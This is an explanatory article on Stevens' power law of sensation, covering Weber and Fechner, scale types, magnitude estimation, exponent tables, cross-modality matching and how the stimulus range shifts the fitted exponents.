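# Stevens' power law of sensation and its dependence on response scales

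## Weber, Fechner and the types of measurement scale

Stevens' power law is a proposed rule in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how the strength of a physical stimulus relates to the strength of the sensation it causes. The rule is R = kSⁿ, where S is the physical intensity of the stimulus (the energy of a tone, say), R is the number an observer gives to its apparent strength, k is a constant that depends on the units, and n is the exponent. Equal ratios of stimulus therefore give equal ratios of response. For example, if doubling the stimulus multiplies the response by 1.25, doubling it again multiplies the response by 1.25 again. The law is named after Stanley Smith Stevens (1906–1973), a Harvard psychologist who in the 1950s asked people to give numbers to loudness, brightness and many other sensations, a procedure known as magnitude estimation. He took the results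 as evidence that people can measure sensation much as they measure length or weight.

Doubts about that conclusion centre on the exponent, n. The British psychologist E. C. Poulton and others showed that n changes with the stimuli, the numbers observers may use and the procedure. Readers therefore have to judge how much of a fitted curve comes from the senses and how much from people's habits with numbers. Researchers who fit smooth trends to AI systems' test scores face a related problem, because the scoring rule affects the shape of the trend.

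When Stevens began his work, psychologists had had a law of sensation for almost a century, and a group of physicists had recently argued that no such law was possible.

### Weber's law and Fechner's law

In the first half of the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber studied how small a difference people can detect. A practised observer who could just tell a weight of 29 drams from one of 30 could also just tell 29 ounces from 30, although an ounce is many times heavier than a dram. Detection therefore depended on the relative difference between the weights, not the absolute difference. Weber's law generalises this finding as ΔS = cS, where ΔS is the just noticeable difference (the smallest change an observer can detect in a stimulus of magnitude S) and c is a constant called Weber's fraction, which is 1/29 in this example.

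Weber's law is approximate. It fails for very weak stimuli, and *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) points out that Fechner, who built on the law, knew it held only in a middle range. The size of a just noticeable difference is also partly a convention. As the gap between two nearly equal weights widens, the observer gradually becomes more likely to pick the heavier one, and the experimenter chooses the success rate that counts as noticing. A lower required success rate gives a smaller Weber fraction.

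Weber's law describes how well people can tell stimuli apart, but not how strong those stimuli feel. In *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), the German physicist and philosopher Gustav Theodor Fechner proposed a way to measure the strength of sensations. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* describes this change as a move from ordering sensations to quantifying them, for which Fechner needed a unit. The just noticeable difference can serve as that unit if all just noticeable differences feel equal, an assumption that Weber's experiments did not test.

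The usual derivation then takes a few lines. Start at S₀, the weakest stimulus an observer can detect, and count the sensation there as zero. One just noticeable step up brings the stimulus to S₀(1 + c). The next step is a fraction c of this new, larger value, so it leads to S₀(1 + c)², and after m steps the stimulus is

S = S₀(1 + c)ᵐ.

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps: m = log(S/S₀) / log(1 + c). If every step adds the same amount C of sensation, the total is mC, and so

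sensation = K log(S/S₀), with K = C / log(1 + c).

Under Fechner's law, equal ratios of stimulus produce equal *differences* in sensation, whereas under Stevens' law they produce equal *ratios* of sensation. For example, if Weber's fraction for weight is 1/29, doubling a weight takes about 20 just noticeable steps, whether from 29 grams to 58 or from 290 to 580. Fechner assumed that these steps are equal in sensation, so each doubling adds the same amount of felt heaviness.

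The result of the derivation depends mainly on the extra assumption that each just noticeable step adds a fixed amount to the sensation. Suppose instead that each step multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor q, starting from some small positive value. After m steps the sensation has grown by a factor of qᵐ, and substituting the same expression for m gives a power function of S with exponent log q / log(1 + c). If each step made a weight feel 1 per cent heavier, the exponent would be about 0.29. Weber's data are equally compatible with both laws.

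Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner's own derivations did not use just noticeable differences. He started from the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. He added that felt differences sum along a line, so that the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c equals the difference from a to c. Together these require a function F with F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a), and the logarithm is the only well-behaved function that fits. On their reading, the mathematics is sound, and the long tradition of mocking it rests on a misunderstanding that Fechner partly caused by using the name "Weber's law" for both his own principle and Weber's. The derivation still assumes, however, that equal ratios of stimulus *feel* equally different, which is a claim about sensation that a threshold experiment cannot check.

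Stevens thought he could test Fechner's assumption that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. According to *Stanley Smith Stevens*, a memoir by his former student Miller, he drew in 1936 on experiments in which listeners adjusted one tone until it sounded twice as loud as another. Loudness judged this way grew much faster than the number of just noticeable differences, so a step near the top of the range had to cover far more loudness than a step near the bottom. He found no such disparity for pitch. This work led to the sone scale, a numerical scale of loudness on which doubling the number was supposed to mean doubling the loudness. The evidence against Fechner is good, but it depends on treating listeners' judgments of "twice as loud" as literal measurements, and critics soon asked what justified doing so.

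### Four kinds of scale

Measurement scales differ in which features of their numbers carry information. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens proposed sorting scales by the changes one can make to all their numbers at once without losing information. At one extreme, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, which a team can swap freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, in 1959 he also separated logarithmic interval scales from ordinary interval scales. Four types matter for the power law. In the table, a is any positive number, b any number and p any positive power.

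| Scale | Permitted change | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function of x | Order | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10: relabelling the hardest mineral 40 instead of 10 loses nothing |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b | Equality of differences | 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F: the steps are still equal, but 68 is not twice 50 |
| Logarithmic interval | x becomes axᵖ | Equality of ratios | 2, 4 and 8, when squared, become 4, 16 and 64: the two ratios still match, but each is now 4 instead of 2 |
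| Ratio | x becomes ax | The ratios themselves | 5 and 10 inches become 12.7 and 25.4 cm: the second length is still double the first |

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, so equal steps on it can represent very unequal differences in hardness. Geologists assign its numbers by testing which mineral scratches which. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, cites later measurements, made by other methods, in which the gap between hardness 9 and 10 was larger than the gap between 1 and 9.

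The logarithmic interval scale is the least familiar of the four and the most important here. If observers' numbers form a ratio scale of sensation, an exponent of 0.3 describes how loudness itself grows. If they form only a logarithmic interval scale, raising them all to a positive power p is equally valid and turns kSⁿ into another power law with exponent np. The relation would still be a power law, but the value of its exponent would mean nothing in itself. On an ordinal scale, even the power form is arbitrary, because an increasing function can turn Fechner's logarithmic law into Stevens' power law.

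### The Ferguson committee and Stevens' reply

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists, chaired by the physicist Allan Ferguson, to report on whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" were possible. The members argued for seven years and used the sone scale as the test case for their final report of 1940. According to Stevens, none of the 19 members changed their opinion.

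The hardest objections came from physicists who followed Norman Campbell's theory of measurement. According to Reese, Campbell required an experimental way to order objects by the property being measured and a physical way to add them. To build a scale of weight, one calls an object 1, finds another that balances it, places both in one pan, and calls whatever balances the pair 2. Saying that one thing weighs twice as much as another then describes a result obtained on a balance. Nobody has a comparable operation for loudness, since a listener cannot add one sensation of loudness to another and find a third that equals the sum. One member of the committee concluded that any quantitative law linking sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations meant. Another, J. Guild, complained that to call the psychologists' procedures measurement "merely debases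 the coinage of verbal intercourse".

The demand for addition seems too strong, because physicists measure density and temperature even though nobody adds either by putting samples together. Campbell called such cases derived measurement. Density, for example, can be measured as the ratio of mass to volume because a dependable law connects those two quantities, which people can already measure. But he didn't accept that sensation could be measured this way either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought none of the regularities psychophysicists had found was universal enough to count as a law of the required kind. The later evidence that exponents shift bears much more on this objection than on the one about addition.

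Stevens replied in *Science* in 1946. He defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and presented this as a paraphrase of Campbell. It was a loose paraphrase, because in Reese's summary Campbell has numerals assigned according to scientific *laws*, and a law, unlike a rule, can turn out to be false. Stevens' wider definition largely removes the question of whether sensation is measurable, and the useful question becomes what type of scale a given rule produces. Stevens held that a ratio scale requires operations that establish equality, order, equal intervals and equal ratios. Physical addition is a convenient way to establish these, but he did not think it was necessary. He claimed that with three suitable balances one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two in the same pan. For loudness, the operation was the listener's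 judgement. Listeners had judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones and the experimenters had assigned numerals to match, so Stevens considered the sone scale a ratio scale, within the limits of error.

Stevens was largely right about addition, and later theory supports him. In the 1960s R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that one can construct additive scales for two properties using only the way they jointly order a third, without laying objects end to end. But their method requires the orderings to pass specific tests, which data can fail, so a rule for assigning numbers is not enough by itself.

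Critics have focused on that gap in Stevens' reply ever since. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates two tasks: finding out whether an attribute is quantitative at all, which is a scientific question whose answer could be no, and devising procedures to estimate its amounts. He argues that psychologists from Fechner onwards skipped the first task and that Stevens' definition gave them an excuse. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* goes further and blames the definition for cutting off psychological measurement from measurement in physics. McGrane (2015), in *Stevens’ forgotten crossroads*, is more sympathetic to Stevens' circumstances, arguing that physicists of the time had three competing traditions of thought about measurement and that the resulting uncertainty gave Stevens both an opportunity and a rationale.

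Michell's distinction seems hard to dismiss. A consistent rule for assigning numerals shows only that the experimenter has been consistent. Stevens' definition of measurement cannot establish whether a listener who reports "twice as loud" has detected a ratio of 2 in anything. Stevens would at least need the numbers to hold up when tested, and from the 1950s his main evidence was a straight line on a log-log plot.

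### Reading a log-log plot

A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, so that equal distances stand for equal ratios: the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of both sides of R = kSⁿ gives

log R = log k + n log S,

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is the exponent n and its height depends on k. Two points on the line are enough to find the slope: divide the logarithm of the ratio of the responses by the logarithm of the ratio of the stimuli. In Stevens' loudness experiments, Miller reports, the numbers doubled with every 10 decibels, which is a tenfold increase in energy. The slope is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3. The exponents in this line of work ran from about 0.3 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. At 0.3, doubling the stimulus raises the response by 23 per cent; at 3.5 it multiplies the response by 11.

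Each change permitted in the table has a different effect on the line in the plot. Multiplying every response by a constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, adding a constant bends it, and raising every response to a power changes its slope. The exponent also depends on which physical quantity is used to measure the stimulus. Sound energy is proportional to the square of sound pressure, so an exponent of 0.3 for energy becomes 0.6 for pressure, even though listeners heard the same sounds.

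When both axes are logarithmic, responses that follow Fechner's law make a curve that is steep near the threshold and flatter further up. Its slope at stimulus intensity S is 1 / ln(S/S₀), where S₀ is the threshold and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope is 0.43 at ten times the threshold, 0.22 at a hundred times and 0.14 at a thousand. The same responses would make a straight line if only the stimulus axis were logarithmic. Over a wide range of intensities, the two laws are easy to tell apart. Over a short range well above the threshold, the curve is nearly straight and scatter in the data can hide the bend. Logarithmic axes also make scatter look small. If each unit on the response axis is a factor of ten, a response 25 per cent too high is only a tenth of a unit above the line.

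When points lie close to a straight line on log-log axes, the slope, which is the exponent, is roughly the logarithm of the response range divided by the logarithm of the stimulus range. Each range is the ratio of the largest value to the smallest. If an observer's numbers run from 1 to 10 over a stimulus range of 1,000 to 1, the exponent is about one third. The same numbers over a stimulus range of 100 to 1 give an exponent of about one half.

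## How magnitude estimation produces a power law

In a magnitude estimation experiment, observers give numbers to a series of lights, sounds or weights, one at a time. The experimenter averages the numbers over observers, takes logarithms and fits a line. Every step involves choices, and some of them affect the exponent.

### Collecting the numbers

The experimenter first picks a set of stimuli of known physical intensity. *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* (Poulton, 1967) lists the stimuli behind 21 of Stevens' exponents. Listeners in the 1956 loudness study heard sounds from 30 to 100 decibels, so the strongest had ten million times the energy of the weakest. In a study of heaviness, the weights ran from 19 to 193 grams, a ratio of about 10 to 1. In a study of electric shock, the currents ran from 0.38 to 1.15 milliamperes, a ratio of only 3 to 1,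 presumably because much stronger shocks would have been painful.

The experimenter then asks for numbers in proportion to the sensation, so a sound that seems twice as loud as another should get a number twice as large. This requires observers to judge ratios. Observers who instead sort sounds into evenly spaced steps, a procedure called category rating, produce a different curve.

Observers also have to report how loud a sound seems rather than guess how many decibels the earphone is producing, as Stevens explained in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (1958). He thought some experienced listeners could do either on request, though guessing decibels takes a lot of training. Decibels are logarithms of energy, so a listener who guessed them correctly would produce Fechner's logarithmic curve, regardless of how loud the sounds seemed.

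Magnitude estimation has two main versions. In one, the experimenter presents a reference stimulus, the standard, and assigns it a number, the modulus. If the standard is a medium-loud tone and the modulus is 10, a tone that seems half as loud should get a 5. In the other version there is no modulus, and observers choose their own unit. One listener may use numbers from 1 to 50 and another from 20 to 1,000, but their judgements agree if the ratios match. Stevens thought that restricting observers often biased such judgements, which is a reason to let them choose their own unit.

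The stimuli come in irregular order. If they came in order of strength, an observer could simply count upwards without listening very carefully.

### From numbers to a slope

Observers can give very different numbers to the same stimulus, so the choice of average matters. Suppose five listeners rate one tone 4, 5, 8, 10 and 200. The arithmetic mean is 45, which is far from all five ratings. The median, or middle value, is 8. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, is 12.6.

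Stevens recommended the median because one eccentric observer doesn't change it much, however extreme their estimates are. The logarithm of the median is also the median of the logarithms, so the experimenter can take logs before or after finding the median. The geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms, converted back from a logarithm. It gives every observer's ratios the same weight, whether the observer's numbers are in the units or the hundreds. Stevens found that the median and the geometric mean were often close.

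The last step is to fit a line to the medians. The medians in this table are invented, for an experiment in which the experimenter assigned the number 10 to an 80-decibel tone.

| Tone (decibels) | Energy relative to the weakest tone | Median response | Response on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 70 | 100 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 18 | 19.6 |
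| 100 | 100,000 | 42 | 38.7 |

The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Here it gives a slope of 0.29 against energy, or 0.59 against sound pressure. Least squares gives a slope for any set of points, whether or not they follow a straight line, so the slope is not evidence for a power law. The evidence comes from the gaps. None here is larger than about 9 per cent, which looks like a good fit on a log-log plot. However, the medians lie above the line at both ends and mostly below it in between, as they would if the true relation curved slightly upwards, though six points are too few to tell whether it does.

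A rise of 10 decibels multiplies sound pressure by √10, or 3.16. With Stevens' exponent of 0.6 for pressure, loudness grows by a factor of 3.16⁰·⁶, which is about 2. Going from 30 to 100 decibels takes seven such steps and multiplies loudness by about 126.

The simple formula fails for very weak stimuli. Joseph C. Stevens, in the encyclopedia entry *Psychophysics*, gives a corrected version, R = k(S − S₀)ⁿ, where S₀ is roughly the weakest stimulus an observer can detect. With an exponent of 0.6, the correction lowers the predicted response by 34 per cent at twice the threshold and by less than 1 per cent at a hundred times the threshold. The correction seems reasonable, since a stimulus that nobody can detect should have no apparent strength. But unless a separate experiment has already fixed the threshold, S₀ is one more number the experimenter can adjust when the points do not fall on a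 line.

### Exponents from brightness to electric shock

Stevens and his colleagues repeated the procedure on many continua (dimensions along which a sensation can vary). The exponents below come from a list that Joseph Stevens adapted from S. S. Stevens' 1957 paper. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how much the stimulus has to grow for the sensation to double.

| Continuum | Stimulus | Exponent | Growth in stimulus that doubles the response |
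|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Patch of light 5° wide, seen in the dark | 0.33 | 8.2 times |
| Smell | Coffee odour | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| Loudness | Sound pressure, both ears | 0.6 | 3.2 times |
| Visual area | Projected square | 0.7 | 2.7 times |
| Visual length | Projected line | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Taste | Sucrose | 1.3 | 1.7 times |
| Heaviness | Lifted weights | 1.45 | 1.6 times |
| Force of handgrip | Squeezing a hand dynamometer | 1.7 | 1.5 times |
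| Electric shock | Current through the fingers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

Length is the only continuum in the table for which observers' numbers are proportional to the physical measurement. For brightness, the numbers grow much more slowly than the light's intensity. But a 22 per cent increase in current doubles the apparent strength of an electric shock.

The exponent varies with the stimulus and conditions, even within one sense. For brightness, it is 0.33 for a patch of light and 0.5 for a point. For vibration on the finger, it is 0.95 at 60 cycles per second and 0.6 at 250. For sweetness, it is 0.8 for saccharine and 1.3 for sucrose. Joseph Stevens treats such shifts as information about the sense organs. When the eye adapts to bright light, for instance, the threshold rises, the constant k falls and the exponent increases slightly. Using measurements of these changes, he could predict how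 bright a light would look to an eye in any state of adaptation.

The evidence that these relations are power laws is much better for some continua than for others. According to Poulton, the brightness study covered a stimulus range of a million to one, wide enough to distinguish a power law from a logarithmic law, but the shock study covered only 3 to 1. Poulton also noticed that continua with narrow stimulus ranges tended to have high exponents, and suspected that the narrow ranges were partly responsible.

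### Prothetic and metathetic continua

Pitch does not follow a power law. Psychologists measure apparent pitch in mels, a scale built from listeners' judgements much as the sone scale was for loudness. Stevens accepted that mels are not a power function of frequency, but he did not count this as a failure of the law because he thought pitch was a different sort of continuum.

In *On the psychophysical law*, Stevens (1957) distinguished prothetic continua, which concern *how much*, from metathetic continua, which concern *what kind* or *where*. Loudness, brightness, heaviness and duration are prothetic, while pitch, the position of a point and the tilt of a line are metathetic. He suspected that the two kinds differ physiologically, with a louder sound adding to existing excitation and a higher pitch moving the excitation to another place. He admitted that too little was known about the physiology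 to be sure, and proposed to classify continua by how judgements on them behave.

Stevens relied mainly on the observation that just noticeable differences feel larger as the stimulus grows on prothetic continua, as he had already found for loudness. In his example, listeners would confuse two loud tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than two faint ones of 1 and 1.5 sones, although the loud tones are twice as far apart in loudness. Fechner's assumption holds on metathetic continua, where all just noticeable differences feel roughly equal.

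He also used three other signs. Category ratings curve when plotted against magnitude estimates on prothetic continua but can be straight on metathetic ones. On prothetic continua, people also tend to judge the second of two equal stimuli to be stronger, which is called the time-order error. The third sign is hysteresis, meaning that judgments depend on the direction in which the observer goes through the stimuli. In one experiment, Stevens gave listeners five keys that played tones. He fixed the two end tones 40 decibels apart and asked the listeners to adjust the three between them until the loudness rose in four equal steps. Listeners who played the keys upwards set the middle tone 5 to 8 decibels higher than those who played them downwards. By Stevens' law, that is a difference of 41 to 74 per cent in loudness.

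The distinction is useful, but it depends partly on the method it is supposed to support. Both the felt size of just noticeable differences and the curvature of category ratings are defined against magnitude estimates, so someone who distrusts the estimates has little reason to trust either criterion. The time-order error and hysteresis don't depend on the estimates, though Stevens acknowledged that experimenters had not tested all four criteria equally thoroughly. But none of the four requires a power law, so a continuum that met them all and still produced some other curve would have counted against him.

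### Stevens' case for a ratio scale

By 1958, Stevens could report that the power law seemed to hold on at least 16 continua, and by 1962 his list had grown to 27. The same two-parameter formula described the taste of sugar, the weight of a lifted object and the pain of a shock. He thought so much agreement was hard to explain unless the observers' numbers were measuring something. The instructions mention neither a power law nor the physical intensity of the stimulus, and observers with no real grasp of how strong their sensations were would probably produce a differently shaped curve for each sense.

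In the nineteenth century, the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau asked eight artists to paint a grey midway between black and white. According to Joseph Stevens, Plateau independently concluded from such work that sensation follows a power function, but he later gave the idea up and psychologists forgot it until the 1950s.

Stevens expected every method, including magnitude estimation, to have its own errors, and he wanted experimenters to cancel them by combining methods with opposite errors. In his view, an experimenter who had asked listeners to halve a loudness should also ask them to double one. To offset errors in magnitude estimation, he suggested magnitude production, in which the experimenter calls out numbers and the observer adjusts the stimulus to match, although in 1958 he said that nobody had yet explored it thoroughly.

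In his posthumous book *Psychophysics*, Stevens (1975) also argued that a power law is useful for vision. When a cloud covers the sun, the light from every part of a scene falls by about the same factor. Under a power law, the brightnesses of the parts then all fall by a common factor, so the ratios between them stay the same and the scene remains recognisable. This is a good reason for a visual system to preserve some relation between the parts, but it does not favour Stevens over Fechner, because under a logarithmic law the differences in brightness stay the same.

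In 1946 Stevens included equal intervals among his requirements for a ratio scale, yet in 1958 he reported that people cannot judge them correctly on prothetic continua. When listeners look for the tone halfway in loudness between two others, they choose one that is softer than their magnitude estimates predict. He argued that people notice small differences more easily among faint sounds than among loud ones, and that this distorts their idea of the midpoint. He therefore took the ratio scale directly from observers' numbers and worked out the equal intervals from that. This meant trusting the numbers over the midpoint judgments when the two conflicted. His explanation of the bias is plausible, but a critic could equally suspect the numbers.

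### Matching one sense against another

Cross-modality matching was Stevens' best answer to that suspicion, because the observer gives no numbers. The observer adjusts a stimulus for one sense until it feels as strong as a stimulus for another, for example by squeezing a handle until the effort seems as intense as the brightness of a light.

If both senses follow power laws, the matches between them should too, with an exponent equal to the exponent for light divided by the exponent for grip. Suppose that in suitable units the felt force of a grip is F¹·⁷, where F is its physical force, and the brightness of a light is L⁰·³³, where L is its physical intensity. When the two feel equal, F¹·⁷ = L⁰·³³, so F = L⁰·³³ᐟ¹·⁷ = L⁰·¹⁹.

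Stevens, Mack and Stevens (1960), in *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip*, tested this idea with students and professional staff. They squeezed a hand dynamometer, which records the force of a grip, to match electric currents, lights, noises, tones and vibrations of various strengths. Dividing the exponents from magnitude estimation by 1.7, the exponent for grip, gives these predictions:

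| Stimulus | Exponent from magnitude estimates | Predicted exponent for matching grip |
|---|---|---|
| Electric current | 3.5 | 2.06 |
| Vibration at 60 cycles per second | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Tone or noise (sound pressure) | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Light | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The predictions differ enough to make this a serious test. Doubling the matching squeeze takes only a 40 per cent increase in current, but a light has to become about 36 times as intense. Stevens and colleagues reported that the scales they had obtained independently from number estimates predicted the form of all five matching functions. S. S. Stevens later used handgrip to measure nine other continua, and Joseph Stevens describes the exponents from cross-modality matching as predictable within experimental error.

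In a related experiment, Joseph Stevens showed observers two lights and had them adjust two sounds until one seemed louder than the other by the same ratio as one light seemed brighter than the other. Because the exponents for loudness and brightness are both about 0.3 when the stimulus is measured as energy, the sounds should have the same energy ratio as the lights. Stevens reported that the two ratios approximately matched.

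These results are the strongest part of his case. Ten continua form 45 pairs, and just ten exponents have to predict the outcome of matching any pair. If people used numbers in unrelated ways for lights and shocks, the predictions would fail. But matching fixes the exponents only relative to one another, as Stevens recognised for the matching of ratios. Doubling both 0.33 and 1.7 would leave the predicted 0.19 unchanged, so he still needed observers' numbers to determine the exponents' actual values.

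### The sone scale and noise control

The sone scale, which Stevens had introduced in the 1930s, became the law's main practical application. In the 1950s he gave it a simple formula for a tone of 1,000 hertz:

log L = 0.03N − 1.2,

where L is the loudness in sones and N is the level in decibels. A 40-decibel tone therefore has a loudness of 1 sone, a 50-decibel tone 2 sones and a 60-decibel tone 4. An international standard of 1959, ISO R131, used this relation. To place any other sound on the scale, listeners can adjust the 1,000-hertz tone until it is equally loud. A hum that matches the tone at 60 decibels has a loudness of 4 sones.

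Acoustical engineers wanted to predict how loud a noise would seem without assembling a panel of listeners every time. Stevens developed a method of calculating the loudness of a complex noise from its measured spectrum, and cited the method as an example of the law's usefulness. The scale also helps explain why noise control can be disappointing. Switching off one of two identical machines halves the sound energy, but by Stevens' exponent it reduces the loudness by only about 19 per cent. Halving the loudness requires removing 90 per cent of the energy.

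Much of this work would still be valid even if sones were not a true ratio scale. Deciding which of two noises is louder only requires listeners to match each one to a tone. An engineer needs the ratio scale, however, to tell a client that a new design is half as loud. Acousticians have nevertheless adopted the law. The Acoustical Society of America's standard terminology includes an entry, *psychophysical power law*, that gives the formula with a threshold term and describes the law as a replacement for the Weber–Fechner equation.

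## How the range of stimuli changes the exponent

Poulton's suspicion that narrow stimulus ranges produce high exponents has some simple algebra behind it. Write R = kSⁿ for the strongest stimulus in an experiment, write it again for the weakest, and divide:

Rₘₐₓ / Rₘᵢₙ = (Sₘₐₓ / Sₘᵢₙ)ⁿ.

The constant k cancels. The left side is the response range and the bracket on the right is the stimulus range, so taking logarithms gives

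n = log(response range) / log(stimulus range).

For an exact power law, the rule of thumb for reading a slope off a log-log plot is therefore an identity.

The identity does not show which of the three quantities depends on the others. Stevens thought that the sense organ fixes the exponent, so the response range depends on the stimulus range. If the exponent for sound pressure is 0.6, tones covering 40 decibels (a pressure range of 100 to 1) should produce responses with a range of 16 to 1, and tones covering 80 decibels should produce a range of 251 to 1. But if people instead spread a habitual span of numbers, say 1 to 50, over whatever they hear, the exponent is 0.85 for the 40-decibel set and 0.42 for the 80-decibel set. In that case, the experimenter unintentionally sets the exponent by choosing the stimulus range.

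A habitual span of numbers would explain only the slope of the line. The points fall on a straight line only if observers also match equal ratios of stimulus intensity with equal ratios of numbers.

### Poulton's 21 exponents

Poulton recorded the stimulus range for 21 of Stevens' 27 continua, leaving out those without adequate published data. Where Stevens' laboratory had used several ranges, he took the one from the first experiment, because that range could have influenced the experimenter and some of the observers in later experiments.

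Poulton then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between exponent and stimulus range, which compares all 210 possible pairs of continua. Tau is +1 if the continuum with the wider range always has the higher exponent and −1 if it always has the lower one. He reported −0.60, which means that, ignoring ties, the wider range went with the lower exponent in about four pairs out of five, far more than chance would produce.

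Poulton also wrote that the stimulus range accounts for "36 percent of the variance" of the exponents, a figure he got by mistakenly squaring a tau of 0.60. Squaring gives a share of variance for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but not for tau, which is a difference between two proportions of pairs. The mistake made his evidence look weaker than it was, as the products of exponent and log range show. By the identity, each product is the logarithm of the response range.

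| Continuum | Stimulus range | Log of stimulus range | Exponent | Product | Implied response range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 3 to 1 | 0.48 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 47 to 1 |
| Force of handgrip | 10 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 50 to 1 |
| Visual length | 27.8 to 1 | 1.44 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 28 to 1 |
| Brightness, 5° target | 1,000,000 to 1 | 6.00 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 95 to 1 |
| Loudness, both ears (sound pressure) | 3,160 to 1 | 3.50 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 126 to 1 |

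The loudness row needs a change of units because Poulton listed a range of sound energy, ten million to one, beside an exponent for sound pressure, 0.6. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of that range, 7, by 0.6 gives 4.2, or a response range of nearly 16,000 to 1, far larger than any observer in the experiment produced. The range of seventy decibels is 3,160 to 1 in sound pressure, and with that figure loudness fits the pattern of the other rows.

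The stimulus ranges in the table differ widely and the exponents differ tenfold, but the implied response ranges all lie between 28 to 1 and 126 to 1. The other continua behave similarly. In consistent units, the 21 products of exponent and log stimulus range run from about 1.0 for cold to 2.1 for loudness. Their average is 1.53, which corresponds to a response range of 34 to 1.

This regularity doesn't establish that the stimulus range causes the differences in exponent. Stevens did not assign ranges to senses at random. He used a narrow range for shock because shock allows only a narrow range, so every time we compare a narrow range with a wide one, we also compare two senses. Poulton wrote that it was not yet clear how to correct the exponents for stimulus range, or whether doing so was legitimate. He also thought nobody could decide whether experimental choices determined the exponents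 entirely until researchers had measured the effect of each choice separately.

### The largest sensations people could imagine

In the second half of his paper, Poulton tests the exponents outside Stevens' laboratory. If sensation grows faster on some continua than on others, the most intense sensations people ever have should tend to be larger on those continua. The association need not be perfect, because people encounter stronger stimuli for some senses than for others in everyday life.

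Poulton asked 305 adults from a volunteer panel in Cambridge, mostly housewives, none of whom had judged sensations before. Each person considered just one continuum. Those assigned to electric shock, for example, wrote down the number that represented the most severe shock they could experience. He did not mention any stimuli, standard or example numbers, because any of these might have influenced the answer. The eight continua included three with very high exponents and three with very low ones.

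| Sensation | Stevens' exponent | Median number for the most intense experience |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 3.5 | 1,070 |
| Roughness | 1.5 | 49 |
| Warmth | 1.5 | 200 |
| Cold | 1.0 | 100 |
| Hardness | 0.8 | 100 |
| Loudness | 0.6 | 740 |
| Coffee odour | 0.55 | 42 |
| Brightness | 0.33 | 350 |

Shock had both the highest exponent and the highest median, but loudness and brightness, with two of the lowest exponents, had the next highest medians. The rank correlation (tau) between the exponents and the medians was only +0.15, and with geometric means it was −0.04. One person answered infinity for cold and another answered 10¹⁰⁰ for brightness, and Poulton had to leave both out of the geometric means.

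To check whether unreliable answers had hidden a real association, Poulton divided each group in two and compared the halves' rankings. The halves agreed moderately (tau +0.55), and correcting for their disagreement raised the correlation with the exponents only to +0.17. He also asked another 146 people to compare two continua directly. They judged the most severe shock more intense than the brightest light by 24 votes to 4, as expected from the exponents. But they split 16 to 16 on whether the hottest feeling or the loudest noise was more intense, although the exponent for warmth is two and a half times the exponent for loudness.

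Poulton concluded that the exponents have little predictive value outside the conditions in which Stevens measured them. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about stimulus range. With eight continua, tau has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically reliable, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate association. Poulton also acknowledged that the largest sensation depends on the strongest stimulus people meet as well as on the exponent, and that nobody can say whether the brightest light in ordinary life is a "bigger" stimulus than the most severe shock. A sense with a high exponent and a short stimulus range can reach the same peak as a sense with a low exponent and a long range.

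### Teghtsoonian's constant subjective range

The psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian proposed in 1971 that this happens in every sense. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian restated and tested the theory in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities* (1997). Each sense has a dynamic range, which is the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stimulus it can usefully respond to. The eye and ear can distinguish intensities over a range of at least millions to 1. The length of an object held between finger and thumb cannot vary by much more than 100 to 1, and the range of current for electric shock to the fingertips is roughly 3 to 1.

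Teghtsoonian's central assumption is that all these ranges feel equally wide. The loudest bearable sound is as many times louder than the faintest audible one as the worst bearable shock is stronger than the weakest detectable one. Calling that common ratio C, the identity becomes

n = log C / log(dynamic range),

and a sense with a short dynamic range must have a high exponent to fit the same subjective span into it. The theory also implies that cross-modality matching never runs out of room. For every loudness there is a brightness to match.

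To connect this with Stevens' data, Teghtsoonian supposed that experimenters try to use as much of the dynamic range as is practical, and that any one laboratory uses roughly the same proportion of it for each sense. The correlation Poulton found would then reflect real differences between the senses. In 21 of the Stevens group's studies, the Pearson correlation between the exponent and 1 / log(stimulus range) was 0.935, which corresponds to 87 per cent of the variance. Shock is an extreme point that raises the correlation, but the correlation is still about 0.86 without it. The average subjective span was 1.53 log units. If Stevens' stimuli covered three quarters of each dynamic range on a logarithmic scale, the full subjective span would be about 2 log units, or 100 to 1.

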